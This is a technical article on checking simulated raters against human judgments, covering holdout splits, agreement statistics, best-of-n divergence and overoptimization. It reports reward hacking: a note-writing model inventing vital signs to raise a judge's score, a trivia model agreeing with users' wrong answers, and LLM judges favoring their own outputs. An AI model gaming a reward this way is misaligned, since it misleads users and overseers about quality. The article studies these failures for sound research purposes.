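# Validating simulated raters: held-out human labels or fresh human judgments of current outputs

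## Simulated raters, policies and the two kinds of human label

A simulated rater is a model whose scores or choices stand in for human judgments of another model's outputs. Developers use simulated raters to compare language models and to train them. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common. The model that produces the outputs is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

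Because the simulated rater replaces people, developers check it against human judgments. They usually use judgments they already have, most of which are of earlier models' outputs. But training changes what the policy writes, so a rater that matched people closely on earlier outputs may match them poorly on current ones. A score computed on the old judgments would not reveal this.

### Three kinds of rater

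Take the prompt "Why does the Moon have phases?" and this answer: "As the Moon orbits the Earth, we see different amounts of its sunlit half. The cycle takes about 29.5 days." The scores that follow are invented for illustration.

A reward model is a language model that developers have fitted to human comparisons so that it returns a single number for each output. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the usual reward model follows the Bradley-Terry model of preference, in which only differences between scores matter, so a score means nothing alone. The predicted probability that a person prefers output 1 to output 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the Moon answer scores 1.4 and a rival answer that gives the Earth's shadow as the cause scores 0.4, the predicted probability that a person prefers the Moon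 answer is σ(1.0), or about 0.73. Adding five points to both scores would not change that probability.

A prompted LLM judge is a general-purpose language model with written grading instructions. It might give the Moon answer 8 out of 10 or, given both answers, return a letter for the better one. One widely used prompt, which Lambert reproduces, instructs the judge to give a short explanation before its verdict and to disregard the answers' length and order.

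A rubric grader splits the judgment into criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model use a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. A rubric for the Moon question could use those weights as follows.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
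| Attributes the phases to our changing view of the sunlit half | 1.0 | yes |
| Describes where the Moon stands at new and full moon | 0.7 | no |
| Gives the length of the cycle | 0.3 | yes |
| Avoids blaming the Earth's shadow | 0.9 | yes |

The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, which here is 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. A language model decides whether each criterion is met, so a rubric grader contains an LLM judge. The distinction is even less clear in the variant that performed best for Gunjal and colleagues, where the judge received the whole rubric and returned one overall rating from 1 to 10. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version that states pitfalls as faults with negative weights and gives credit when the fault is absent. The Moon answer gets the same score under that version.

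Developers use these substitutes mainly because training needs far more judgments than people can supply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that learn from hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Language models need no fewer judgments. The medical training set of Gunjal and colleagues holds 20,000 prompts, and they sampled 16 answers to each prompt they trained on, so one pass through the set would require 320,000 gradings. Human labels are also slow to arrive. Lambert describes contracts with data vendors that run for weeks and must be booked well ahead, and reports that many new teams skip human data altogether and take feedback from AI models or off-the-shelf reward models. The substitution is fairly recent, and Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of a course on the subject,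 says it became workable with models of GPT-4's class.

According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), research on rubric rewards has focused on writing better rubrics and treated the model that applies them as a fixed detail.

### The training loop and best-of-n

Training repeats three steps. The policy produces several outputs for a prompt, the rater scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Gunjal and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini grade the 16 answers to each prompt. They then applied Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which makes an answer more or less likely depending on how its score compares with its group's average. Each new round uses the updated policy, so the rater scores a slightly different distribution of outputs each time.

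Their best variant beat direct 1–10 scoring by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations. Physicians wrote the benchmark's rubrics, but gpt-4o-mini graded the answers there too, so it is unclear whether physicians reading the answers would see the same improvement.

Best-of-n reduces the loop to one selection step, which draws n outputs from a fixed policy and keeps the one the rater scores highest. No weights change, but the selected outputs follow a new distribution, which one can treat as a separate policy. Raising n increases the optimization pressure, meaning how strongly selection or training has favored a high score from the rater. Under enough pressure, the score can keep rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

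To say how far a policy has moved, researchers use the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before training:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], over outputs y drawn from π

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy answers prompt x with output y, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the reference policy. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. A divergence of 2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) means the current policy's outputs are typically about e², or 7.4, times more likely under it than under the reference. Training often penalizes this divergence. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an objective in which the policy maximizes its average score minus λ times the KL divergence. A larger λ keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

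For best-of-n, the standard figure for KL divergence from the reference policy is ln n − (n−1)/n. To derive it, we rank the policy's possible outputs by the rater's score and call an output's position in that ranking u, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single draw is uniform over u, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n draws. Since ln u averages −1/n over those draws, the result is ln n − (n−1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64.

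*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, gives only an upper bound on the divergence. In the paper's counterexample, the policy has two equally likely outputs and the rater scores one higher than the other. The true divergence stays below ln 2, about 0.69, however large n grows, while the formula's value increases without limit. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1. Long free-form answers generally meet that condition, but one-word answers that the policy gives nearly every time do not.

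### Labels and measures of fidelity

On-policy labels are human judgments of outputs sampled from the current policy. Off-policy labels are human judgments of outputs from other models, typically earlier ones. Practitioners often use "on-policy" more loosely, and Lambert notes that for preference data it tends to cover anything from the current family of models. The strict sense is safer for validation because even one round of training shifts the distribution of the policy's outputs. A holdout is a fixed set of human labels that developers keep out of the rater's training data and use to test the rater. Even an on-policy holdout becomes off-policy when the policy's training resumes.

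Fidelity is how closely a simulated rater reproduces human judgments on a stated distribution of outputs. The most common measure is pairwise agreement, the share of output pairs on which the rater and the human prefer the same output. It ignores the strength of each preference, so small and large errors count equally.

Calibration applies to raters that produce probabilities. Among pairs where a reward model predicts a 73% chance that people will prefer the higher-scoring output, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. A rater can order every pair correctly and still be badly overconfident.

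Signed bias is the average of the rater's score minus the human score, so a positive value means that the rater overrates. It requires the rater and the humans to use the same scale, which a reward model doesn't. The alternative is to measure how often the policy beats a fixed opponent according to the rater, and subtract how often it does so according to people. Pairwise agreement can miss this error completely. If a judge adds one undeserved point to everything the current policy writes, its ranking of that policy's answers doesn't change, so neither does agreement on them, but part of the policy's apparent improvement over its predecessor isn't real.

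Rank correlation across models measures whether the rater and people put a set of models in the same order. One averages the rater's scores and the human scores separately for each model, then compares the two resulting orderings with a coefficient such as Spearman's, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. This is useful for a developer choosing between finished models. It is much weaker evidence about a rater used for training, which must distinguish between two answers to the same prompt, because errors on single answers can cancel out in the averages.

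None of these measures has a natural pass mark of 100%, because people disagree. When Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model, they assumed a 10% chance that a human answers at random. If that were the only source of disagreement, each person would choose correctly 95% of the time, and two people would agree on 90.5% of pairs (0.95² + 0.05²). This assumption leaves out real differences of taste. If 70% of people prefer output A to output B, two people picked at random agree only 58% of the time.

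The natural benchmark is therefore the rate at which two people agree on the same pairs. A simulated rater that agrees with people 72% of the time is doing well if two people agree 74% of the time, but poorly if they agree 90% of the time. A simulated rater can also exceed the human rate. In the 70–30 case, one that always picked A would match a random person 70% of the time, compared with 58% for two people. The human rate has to be measured on the pairs under test, since people split more evenly when two outputs are nearly alike.

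### Agreement on which outputs?

Let a(x, y, y′) equal 1 when the rater and the human prefer the same one of two outputs, y and y′, to prompt x, and 0 when they differ. Pairwise agreement is the average, or expectation, of a. It takes one value on the old policy's pairs and another on the current policy's:

A(old) = E[a(x, y, y′)], with y and y′ drawn from the old policy

A(new) = E[a(x, y, y′)], with y and y′ drawn from the current policy

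The rater, the people and the prompts are the same in both lines, so A(old) and A(new) can differ only because the distribution of pairs differs. A(old) does not constrain a for pairs that the old policy never produces. If the current policy produces only such pairs, A(new) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the value of A(old).

The separation need not be complete. Suppose a rater agrees with people on 80% of ordinary pairs but only 40% of pairs in which an answer cites invented sources. If training raises the share of such pairs from 2% under the old policy to half under the new one, A(old) is 79.2% and A(new) is 60%. A second rater that agrees with people on 80% of both kinds of pair scores 80% under either policy. On a holdout of 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, too large to distinguish 79.2% from 80%, so the holdout can't show which rater will fail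 under the new policy.

The KL divergence limits the gap only weakly. If the outputs in each pair are independent draws, Pinsker's inequality implies that A(old) and A(new) differ by at most the square root of the divergence of the current policy from the old one. This bound is 10 percentage points at 0.01 nats and 80 at the 0.64 nats of best-of-4, and from 1 nat upward it rules out no gap at all. These are worst cases, and actual gaps may be much smaller, but we can't tell from the holdout score alone.

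A rater's fidelity therefore depends on the distribution of outputs it judges. Razin and colleagues define a reward model's accuracy relative to a distribution of output pairs, and they warn that accuracy on off-policy benchmarks may be misleading when the prompts or outputs in training differ substantially from those in the benchmark. They also prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training very slow if its scores barely separate the outputs the policy is likely to produce. A reward model that separates one policy's outputs well may fail to separate another's.

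Published agreement figures can come from pairs of answers quite unlike those the judge grades in training. Gunjal and colleagues tested their judges on roughly 3,000 HealthBench prompts, pairing a practitioner-approved answer with an altered copy and counting the approved answer as the preferred one. This tests whether a judge can detect deliberate edits to a good answer, whereas in training the judge had to grade 16 attempts by a seven-billion-parameter model.

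Christiano and colleagues showed the importance of fresh labels in 2017, when they brought learned reward models to deep reinforcement learning. They trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, a reward model learned from their choices, and the agent trained against the reward model while contractors continued to compare new clips. When the researchers instead gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training, the agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The researchers thought the reward model had captured only part of the true reward because the agent's behavior had shifted during training. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training.

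A program computed the synthetic labels in that comparison from the game's true score, so careless or inconsistent human raters cannot explain the failure. The reward models were small networks trained from scratch, and one built on a large language model may well generalize better from early labels. The experiment also concerned labels used to train a rater rather than to test one. But a holdout drawn from the same early clips would have had the same gap, so the reward model could have scored well on it while the agent kept volleying.

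## Validating on a fixed holdout: how it is done and what it certifies

Developers usually validate a simulated rater on a holdout first, because the labels already exist. The score estimates A(old), the rater's agreement with people on the kind of outputs in the holdout. Even that estimate is sound only if the holdout is separate from everything that shaped the rater, and the simplest way of splitting the labels doesn't keep it separate.

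### Splitting by prompt, person and source model

Preference data usually form a table with one row per labeled pair, and the simplest split assigns rows at random to training or the holdout. This leaks information whenever several rows share a prompt. Suppose people compared all six pairings of four answers to each prompt. After a random 80/20 split, 99.97% of holdout pairs have at least one other pair from the same prompt in training. If the training rows show that people preferred answer A to B and B to C, a reward model that has memorized those results will get the holdout pair A–C right without having learned anything useful for other prompts. A reward model that agreed with people on 85% of pairs from familiar prompts and 70% of pairs from new ones would score about 85% on this holdout, which overstates its accuracy on new prompts by 15 points.

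The remedy is to keep all the rows for a prompt on the same side of the split. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting outputs that earn reward without doing the task properly, groups rows by a hash of the prompt, a short code that is the same for identical texts. Datasets that look separate can also overlap. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) drew 148,211 preference pairs from six public collections, two of them versions of the same dataset. It set aside 24,806 pairs for confirmation, then excluded 2,245 of them (9%) because their prompts also occurred in the training, validation or test sets. Exact matching misses paraphrases, so searching for near-duplicates is also worthwhile.

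If one annotator always prefers bulleted lists, a reward model trained on her labels will learn to predict that preference, and doing so will raise its measured accuracy on a holdout that she also labeled. Reserving all of some annotators' labels for the holdout shows how well the model predicts people it has not learned from.

The models that wrote the outputs matter for a similar reason. A reward model can learn that answers in one model's style usually win, which helps it only until a model with a different style appears. LLM judges may also favor their own writing. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) call this self-bias and warn that earlier studies often confused it with real differences in quality. Arena, a site where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous models, reported in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more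 often than humans prefer those responses. The developer should therefore record which model wrote each output, test on models absent from the training data, and report separately on outputs from the judge's own family.

Holding out prompts, annotators and source models in a single split wastes most of the holdout. If a developer holds out a fifth of each, at most 0.8% of rows (0.2³), or 400 out of 50,000, are new in all three respects. A workable compromise is to split by prompt every time and run separate checks that leave out some annotators or some source models in turn.

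A prompted judge has no training set of this kind, but the language model behind it may have been trained on a public holdout. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a base model that answered a coding problem and then wrote out the next four problems of the test set in order, with their reference solutions and a typo from the original. Human preference labels may leak in the same way, though this is an inference from a leak of questions and answers. The risk is a good reason to keep a private holdout, or at least to write new prompts, as *RewardBench 2* (2025) did.

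### Scoring the rater

For n independent pairs and an observed agreement p, an approximate 95% interval is p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n). With 79% agreement on 1,000 pairs, the interval is 79% ± 2.5 points. Pairs from the same prompt are not independent, because a rater that misreads a question tends to get several of its pairs wrong. If each prompt contributes m pairs and the errors within a prompt have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the interval widens to ±3.5 points. Developers can avoid estimating ρ by bootstrapping: resampling whole prompts many times and taking the spread of the resulting agreement rates.

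To get the human benchmark, a second person has to judge at least part of the holdout without seeing the first person's labels. The comparison must treat the rater and the second person alike. Suppose three people and the rater each pick the better output 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two people then agree on 68% of pairs, and so do the rater and any one person. But the rater agrees with the majority of the three on 73.8% of pairs, because a majority makes fewer mistakes than an individual. A developer who compared 73.8% with 68% would wrongly conclude that the rater was better than a person.

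The human rate can be lower than expected. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) reports a rate of 64.6% on MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers. The 50 open-weight judges tested there averaged 62.6%, only two points lower. The judges reached 69.7% when the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any preference for the first or second position. This step is worth including when validating any pairwise judge.

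A single average can hide large failures, so the results need to be broken down by type of prompt, source model or difficulty. LLMBar, another benchmark in the study, has an easy part and an adversarial part where the answer that looks better is actually worse. The median judge agreed with the human labels on 89% of the easy pairs. On the adversarial pairs, average agreement was 45.6%, which is below chance, while a rule that always chose the shorter answer scored 79.9%. Running such a rule on any holdout is worthwhile because high agreement is weak evidence of good judgment when length alone predicts the labels.

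Training can also improve a judge on one stratum and damage it on another. When Mukherjee and Sitaram fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter judge on 3,349 human labels, its agreement on 365 general test pairs rose from 69.0% to 71.5%, but on 225 safety pairs it fell from 71.6% to 56.9%. They had not tuned the training recipe, so the result may not hold for fine-tuning in general, but a developer who looked only at the general pairs would have missed the drop. Estimates for small strata are less certain, though. One stratum had 47 pairs, which leaves an uncertainty of ±14 points.

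The holdout is most useful for comparing versions of a rater, because every version can judge the same items. The same study fitted a probe, a small classifier that uses a judge's internal activations to predict which answer people prefer. On 590 held-out pairs, the probe beat the judge's own verdicts by 4.9 points, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 8.3. If the two had been tested on separate samples of 590 pairs, the interval would have been about −0.2 to 10.0, and the improvement would have been uncertain. The paired test is more precise because it uses only the items that exactly one of the two gets right, so the difficulty of the items cancels out.

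Repeating such a test takes computing time but no new human labels. Because a fixed set is reused, it also justifies spending more on each label. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), for example, covers image and mixed image-text outputs, with 1,000 expert-labeled pairs for each of four tasks, drawn from 23 models and agents. Few teams could collect that many expert labels after every round of training.

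### Splitting by time: Arena's AutoEval

A more demanding split uses labels collected up to a certain date for training and outputs from models released later for testing. Many of the prompts and voters are then new too. This also resembles how a developer will use the rater, to judge outputs that did not exist when its training data were collected.

Arena has published a large test of this kind. Its AutoEval system, which Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) dates to July 30, ranks a new model before enough people have voted on it. Arena trained a reward model on millions of visitors' votes and uses it in four steps:

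1. Sample real prompts and answers from the site.
2. Have the new model answer the same prompts, replacing one of the two original answers.
3. Score both answers with the reward model and convert the difference into a probability that people would prefer the new one.
4. Combine these simulated votes with the human votes on other models to compute the new model's Arena score.

Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score every model released after that. The rank correlation between these AutoEval scores and the later live scores exceeded 0.98, and most AutoEval scores fell well within the live scores' confidence intervals. In head-to-head comparisons across more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15. Models within five points of each other were too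 close for the human votes to separate.

This is good evidence that a simulated rater can rank unfamiliar models. The scale of the scores explains part of the success. Arena scores follow the Elo convention from chess, in which a 10-point gap means the better model wins about 51.4% of comparisons. Distinguishing that from an even split would take roughly 4,600 human votes, whereas a reward model can generate as many votes as needed.

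Like any rank correlation across models, the result is weak evidence of accuracy on individual answers. Arena reports that its text reward model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than judges built on Gemini 3 and GPT-5, but that comparison doesn't show how often it is right about two answers to one prompt. Even a high rank correlation allows some models to be misplaced. If the coefficient is Spearman's and there are 40 models, a value of 0.98 is compatible with a typical error of 2.3 places, enough to rearrange the top of a leaderboard.

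The larger gap is that Arena's page reports no test on policies trained against this reward model. The test models had little opportunity to learn AutoEval's particular errors, because it was not public until the end of July, though their developers may well have trained them to please people, and perhaps Arena's voters.

In October 2026, Arena announced that training on a combination of preference and rubric rewards, using five million Arena votes, had lifted the image model FLUX.2-dev to second place on its live text-to-image leaderboard. People evidently liked the trained model's images, but checking whether the reward model had predicted their votes accurately requires comparing the reward model's scores for the trained model with its live scores.

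Arena also has a commercial interest in the answer. *New Product*, published under the company's earlier name, LMArena, announced that the company would sell evaluations to enterprises, model laboratories and developers. The company promised to evaluate all models by the same method, and its published comparison with live votes is more than many vendors provide. But Arena both built AutoEval and reported the figures for it, so an outside replication would make them more convincing.

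### Using one holdout to choose among many raters

Reusing the same holdout to compare raters can also inflate the best one's score. If 100 candidate raters each agree with people on exactly 75% of pairs and their errors are independent, the highest score on a 1,000-pair holdout will average about 78.4% because of sampling error alone. The inflation would be smaller for checkpoints from a single training run, because they make similar errors. Developers can correct for it if they know in advance which raters they will compare.

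The correction fails when each new candidate depends on earlier results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated a training set and a holdout of 10,000 records each, with 10,000 random attributes per record. They also assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on both sets but 50% on fresh data.

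The 63% follows from how the attributes were selected. An attribute passed the holdout check only if its correlation with the label there was at least 0.01, and those that passed averaged about 0.015 by chance. Adding 500 of them gives a total signal of 7.6 toward the correct label, against random variation of √500, or 22.4. The ratio is 0.34, and a normal variable with mean 0.34 and standard deviation 1 is positive 63% of the time. Each chance correlation is tiny, but the analyst has selected 500 that all favor the correct label. A developer does something similar by trying rubric criteria one at a time, keeping each one that raises agreement on the holdout, and then reporting the finished rubric's agreement on that same holdout.

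Dwork and colleagues' solution is Thresholdout, an algorithm that answers the analyst's questions about the holdout. The analyst may examine the training set freely but can't see the holdout directly. For each question, such as a rater's agreement rate, the algorithm compares the training value with the holdout value. If they differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout value with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering once the budget runs out. The noise limits how much the answers can depend on any single record, an idea from differential privacy. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting.

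In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted questions grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this restriction on overfitted questions as the method's main limit and proposes returning only yes-or-no answers. The constants are a more immediate obstacle for anyone using human labels. With 100 questions, a budget of one, a tolerance of five points and a 5% chance of failure, the main theorem requires about 5.5 million labeled items. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in their experiment.

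Another argument in their paper suits a smaller holdout. Ten pass-or-fail answers have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, so they can lead the developer to at most 1,024 different final raters. The chance that the holdout badly overstates the chosen rater's performance is therefore at most 1,024 times the chance for a rater fixed in advance. With 2,000 independent pairs, the bound on the chance of an overstatement of five points or more is just under 5%. With 1,000 pairs, the bound exceeds 100%, so it is useless. A developer can apply this without a special algorithm by having a colleague hold the labels and report only whether each candidate passes. The developer can also tune on one set and open a second set only once, for the final rater.

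These methods keep the developer's choices from distorting the estimate of A(old), but they can't turn it into an estimate of A(new). The guarantee for Thresholdout assumes that the holdout is a random sample from the distribution the analyst is asking about, and a holdout of the old policy's outputs is not a random sample of the current policy's outputs.

### When a holdout is enough

A developer can rely on a holdout alone when choosing among finished models that nobody has trained or filtered against the rater, as in Arena's test. A developer can also rely on one when checking whether a revised judge prompt has made a rater worse on familiar outputs. Both tasks are comparisons, so errors that affect the two sides equally cancel out.

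The rater's errors no longer cancel if one of the candidates has been optimized against the rater. Suppose a model truly wins half its comparisons with a rival, but has learned a habit the rater overrates, so the rater gives it a 53% win rate. On Arena's scale that is an undeserved lead of 21 points, more than the 15-point gap beyond which AutoEval made no mistakes in the published test.

The outputs also have to resemble those in the holdout. Similar prompts are not enough, because the policy may have changed the length, format or style of argument of its outputs. How much worse a rater can do on unfamiliar material varies, but Mukherjee and Sitaram's probe did well on held-out pairs from the benchmarks it had trained on and failed when they transferred it to other benchmarks without new labels.

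No one has published a threshold for how much optimization is little enough. Best-of-2 is about the mildest form of selection, but its KL divergence of up to 0.19 nats already gives a Pinsker bound of 44 points, which is too loose to answer the question. Answering it requires evidence about the outputs themselves, which the holdout score doesn't provide during training. With a fixed rater and fixed pairs, the score stays the same however far the policy moves.

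## Why optimizing against a rater moves outputs to where it errs

Training a policy against a simulated rater can make the rater agree less with people, through drift and selection. Drift occurs when the policy starts producing outputs unlike the labeled ones the rater relies on, which leaves the rater with less evidence for its scores. Any change to the policy can cause drift, even an upgrade that didn't involve the rater. Selection occurs only when the rater's scores determine which outputs become more common. An output can score well because it is good or because the rater overrates it, and favoring high scores favors both kinds. The rater therefore tends to overrate the selected outputs, which makes this shift more harmful than an accidental one.

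Razin and colleagues measured something close to drift alone. They trained a reward model on pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested it on outputs from that dataset and from a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Nobody had yet trained the language model against the reward model, so selection played no part. The reward model's accuracy, scored against a stronger reward model's labels instead of people's, was 76.2% on the dataset's outputs and 58.7% on the language model's. Part of that gap exists because the language model's outputs were harder to rank. A reward model trained entirely on those outputs reached only 66.0% on them, so unfamiliarity explains perhaps 7 of the 17.5 points.

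Selection does damage even without drift, as a small calculation shows.

### A rater with purely random errors

Suppose the true quality of the old policy's outputs follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rater's score is the true quality plus an error, which is independent of quality and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.75. This rater has no bias, since its errors average zero.

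The rater's scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.75²), or 1.25, and their correlation with true quality is 1/1.25, or 0.8. For two random outputs, the difference in score and the difference in quality also have a correlation of 0.8. Both differences are normal with mean zero, so they have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(0.8)/π, which is 79.5%. A holdout would show about 80% agreement.

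With best-of-1,000 selection, the winning score averages 4.05, because the largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24 and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.25. Quality accounts for 1/1.5625, or 0.64, of the score's variance, so the true gain averages 0.64 × 4.05, or 2.59. The other 1.46 is error. The rater's errors average zero on the old policy's outputs and +1.46 on the selected ones, although the rater has not changed and every selected output came from the old policy.

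Agreement also falls when the rater compares two outputs for the same prompt, each the highest-scoring of its own 1,000 draws. Both scores are near the top of the range, and such scores have a standard deviation of only 0.44. But among outputs with the same score, true quality still varies with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the two scores are u₁ and u₂, the higher-scoring output is truly better with probability Φ(0.64·|u₁ − u₂| / 0.85), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution and 0.85 is 0.6 × √2. This probability averages about 64% over selected pairs.

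| Outputs drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Gain reported by the rater | True gain | Agreement on selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.92 | 1.23 | 71% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.13 | 2.01 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.05 | 2.59 | 64% |

True quality rises in every row. Under these assumptions, 64% of the reported gain is real for any n, so optimizing against this rater is worthwhile. A developer would misjudge only the size of the gain and how well the rater now distinguishes good outputs from better ones. Agreement falls partly because the pairs are closer in quality, and two people would also agree less often on such pairs, so the fall does not prove that training has gone wrong.

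If an unrelated upgrade instead raised every output's true quality by the same 2.59 and left the rater's errors unchanged, the rater's scores would rise by 2.59 and agreement would stay at 80%.

Drift and selection can also compound. Suppose the policy has moved to unfamiliar outputs on which the rater's errors still average zero but have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 0.75. Agreement on random pairs of these outputs is 69%. Selecting the best of 1,000 by the rater's score gives a reported gain of 5.84 and a true gain of 1.80, so more than two thirds of the apparent improvement is error.

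### A rare flaw that the rater overrates

Real raters also make systematic errors. Suppose one in 1,000 of the old policy's outputs contains a particular flaw, such as an invented quotation, and the rater scores these outputs above all others.

In a holdout of 2,000 pairs, about four of the 4,000 outputs are flawed. If the rater got all the pairs containing them wrong, agreement would fall by at most 0.2 percentage points, which nobody would notice in practice because the standard error is about 0.9 points. Best-of-1,000, however, draws at least one flawed output on 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, of prompts and selects a flawed output every time it does, so the share of outputs with the flaw rises from 0.1% to 63%.

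Suppose people always prefer the unflawed output when only one of the two has the flaw, and the rater agrees with them on 80% of all other pairs. The rater then agrees with people on 79.8% of the old policy's pairs. Among selected pairs, 46% have exactly one flawed output and the rater is wrong about all of those, so it agrees with people on 43% of selected pairs.

True quality can now fall. If flawed outputs have an average quality of −2 and the rest behave as in the first example, the true gain is 1.20 for best-of-10, 1.62 for best-of-100 and −0.31 for best-of-1,000. The rater's score rises throughout, and the holdout doesn't reveal the decline. This is overoptimization, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same rise and fall in 2023.

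Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) produced such a failure in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. A language model with four billion parameters wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and an LLM judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge's rubric rewarded recorded vital signs, so the judge overrated notes with invented ones. Only 1.6% of the untrained model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs, so a sample of eight had only a 12% chance of including such a note. The researchers labeled eight of the untrained model's notes, had another model revise the rubric based on those labels, and trained the note-writer against the revised judge. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose to 19.8%. The completeness score went up, but overall quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563 on a 0-to-1 scale.

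When the eight labeled notes came from a distribution weighted toward what the judge would reward, the share fell to 1.0% and quality rose slightly to 0.658. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored quality and flagged the fabrications, so physicians might get somewhat different figures.

The same paper calculates how many labels are needed to correct a rare flaw. In its model, the rater overrates all K bad outputs, and the untrained policy produces one of them with total probability ε. Each label corrects the rater's score for only one output. Making the rater safe to optimize against takes on the order of (K/ε)·log K labels when sampling from the untrained policy, but on the order of K·log K with the best possible sampling scheme. If one output in 1,000 is flawed, sampling from the untrained policy takes about 1,000 times as many labels. The paper calls labels of the untrained policy's outputs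 "on-policy", although they describe the policy before optimization.

A controlled test came close to the predicted ratio. A model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimization and 37.7% of the time after it. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the original model's answers left the error rate above 33%, because nearly all of those answers were correct. Correcting it with 256 labels from the weighted distribution reduced the error rate to 2.1%.

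The assumption that each label corrects only one output is pessimistic. A person who spots one invented vital sign can rewrite the rubric to penalize every invented vital sign, as the clinical experiment shows. But someone has to find the flaw first, and that depends on which outputs people read.

### What a low average error guarantees

A holdout measures average error, and it weights each output by how often the old policy produces it. The new policy has different weights. For each output, let w be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The rater's average error on the new policy is then the average of w times the error over the old policy's outputs. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how large this can be:

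average error on new outputs ≤ √(C × ε²)

Here ε² is the rater's mean squared error on old outputs, and C is the average of w² over those outputs. If the policies are identical, C is 1. If the new policy always produces an output that the old one produced one time in 1,000, C is 1,000.

The rare flaw is the worst case for this inequality. If the rater overrates flawed outputs by δ points and scores everything else correctly, ε² is δ²/1,000. For a policy that always produces the flaw, the bound is √(1,000 × δ²/1,000) = δ, which is the rater's actual error on that policy's outputs. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats a closely related coefficient as an amplification factor for the reward model's error. That coefficient compares the new policy's outputs with the reward model's training data, so a change in the prompts can also raise it.

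*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that no way of using the rater avoids this problem in general. The proof assumes a fixed old policy, a rater with mean squared error ε² on that policy's outputs, and a better policy whose C is at most some chosen value of 16 or more. For any procedure that picks outputs using the rater, there is a case in which the result falls short of the better policy by at least ¼·√(C × ε²). Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the rater's typical error is 0.02, which most developers would consider excellent. With C at 1,000, the shortfall can be about 0.16 or more.

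This is a worst-case result. It shows that low test error doesn't guarantee a good optimized policy, but gives little indication of how often low test error is followed by a bad one. The outcome also depends on the optimization method. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n gets worse once n passes a critical size. Their alternative selection rule limits how far the result can move from the old policy and doesn't deteriorate as n grows, but the lower bound still applies to it.

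Pairwise agreement guarantees even less because it ignores the size of an error. A rater can agree with people on 80% of pairs at almost any value of ε².

### A correlation that holds only near the old policy

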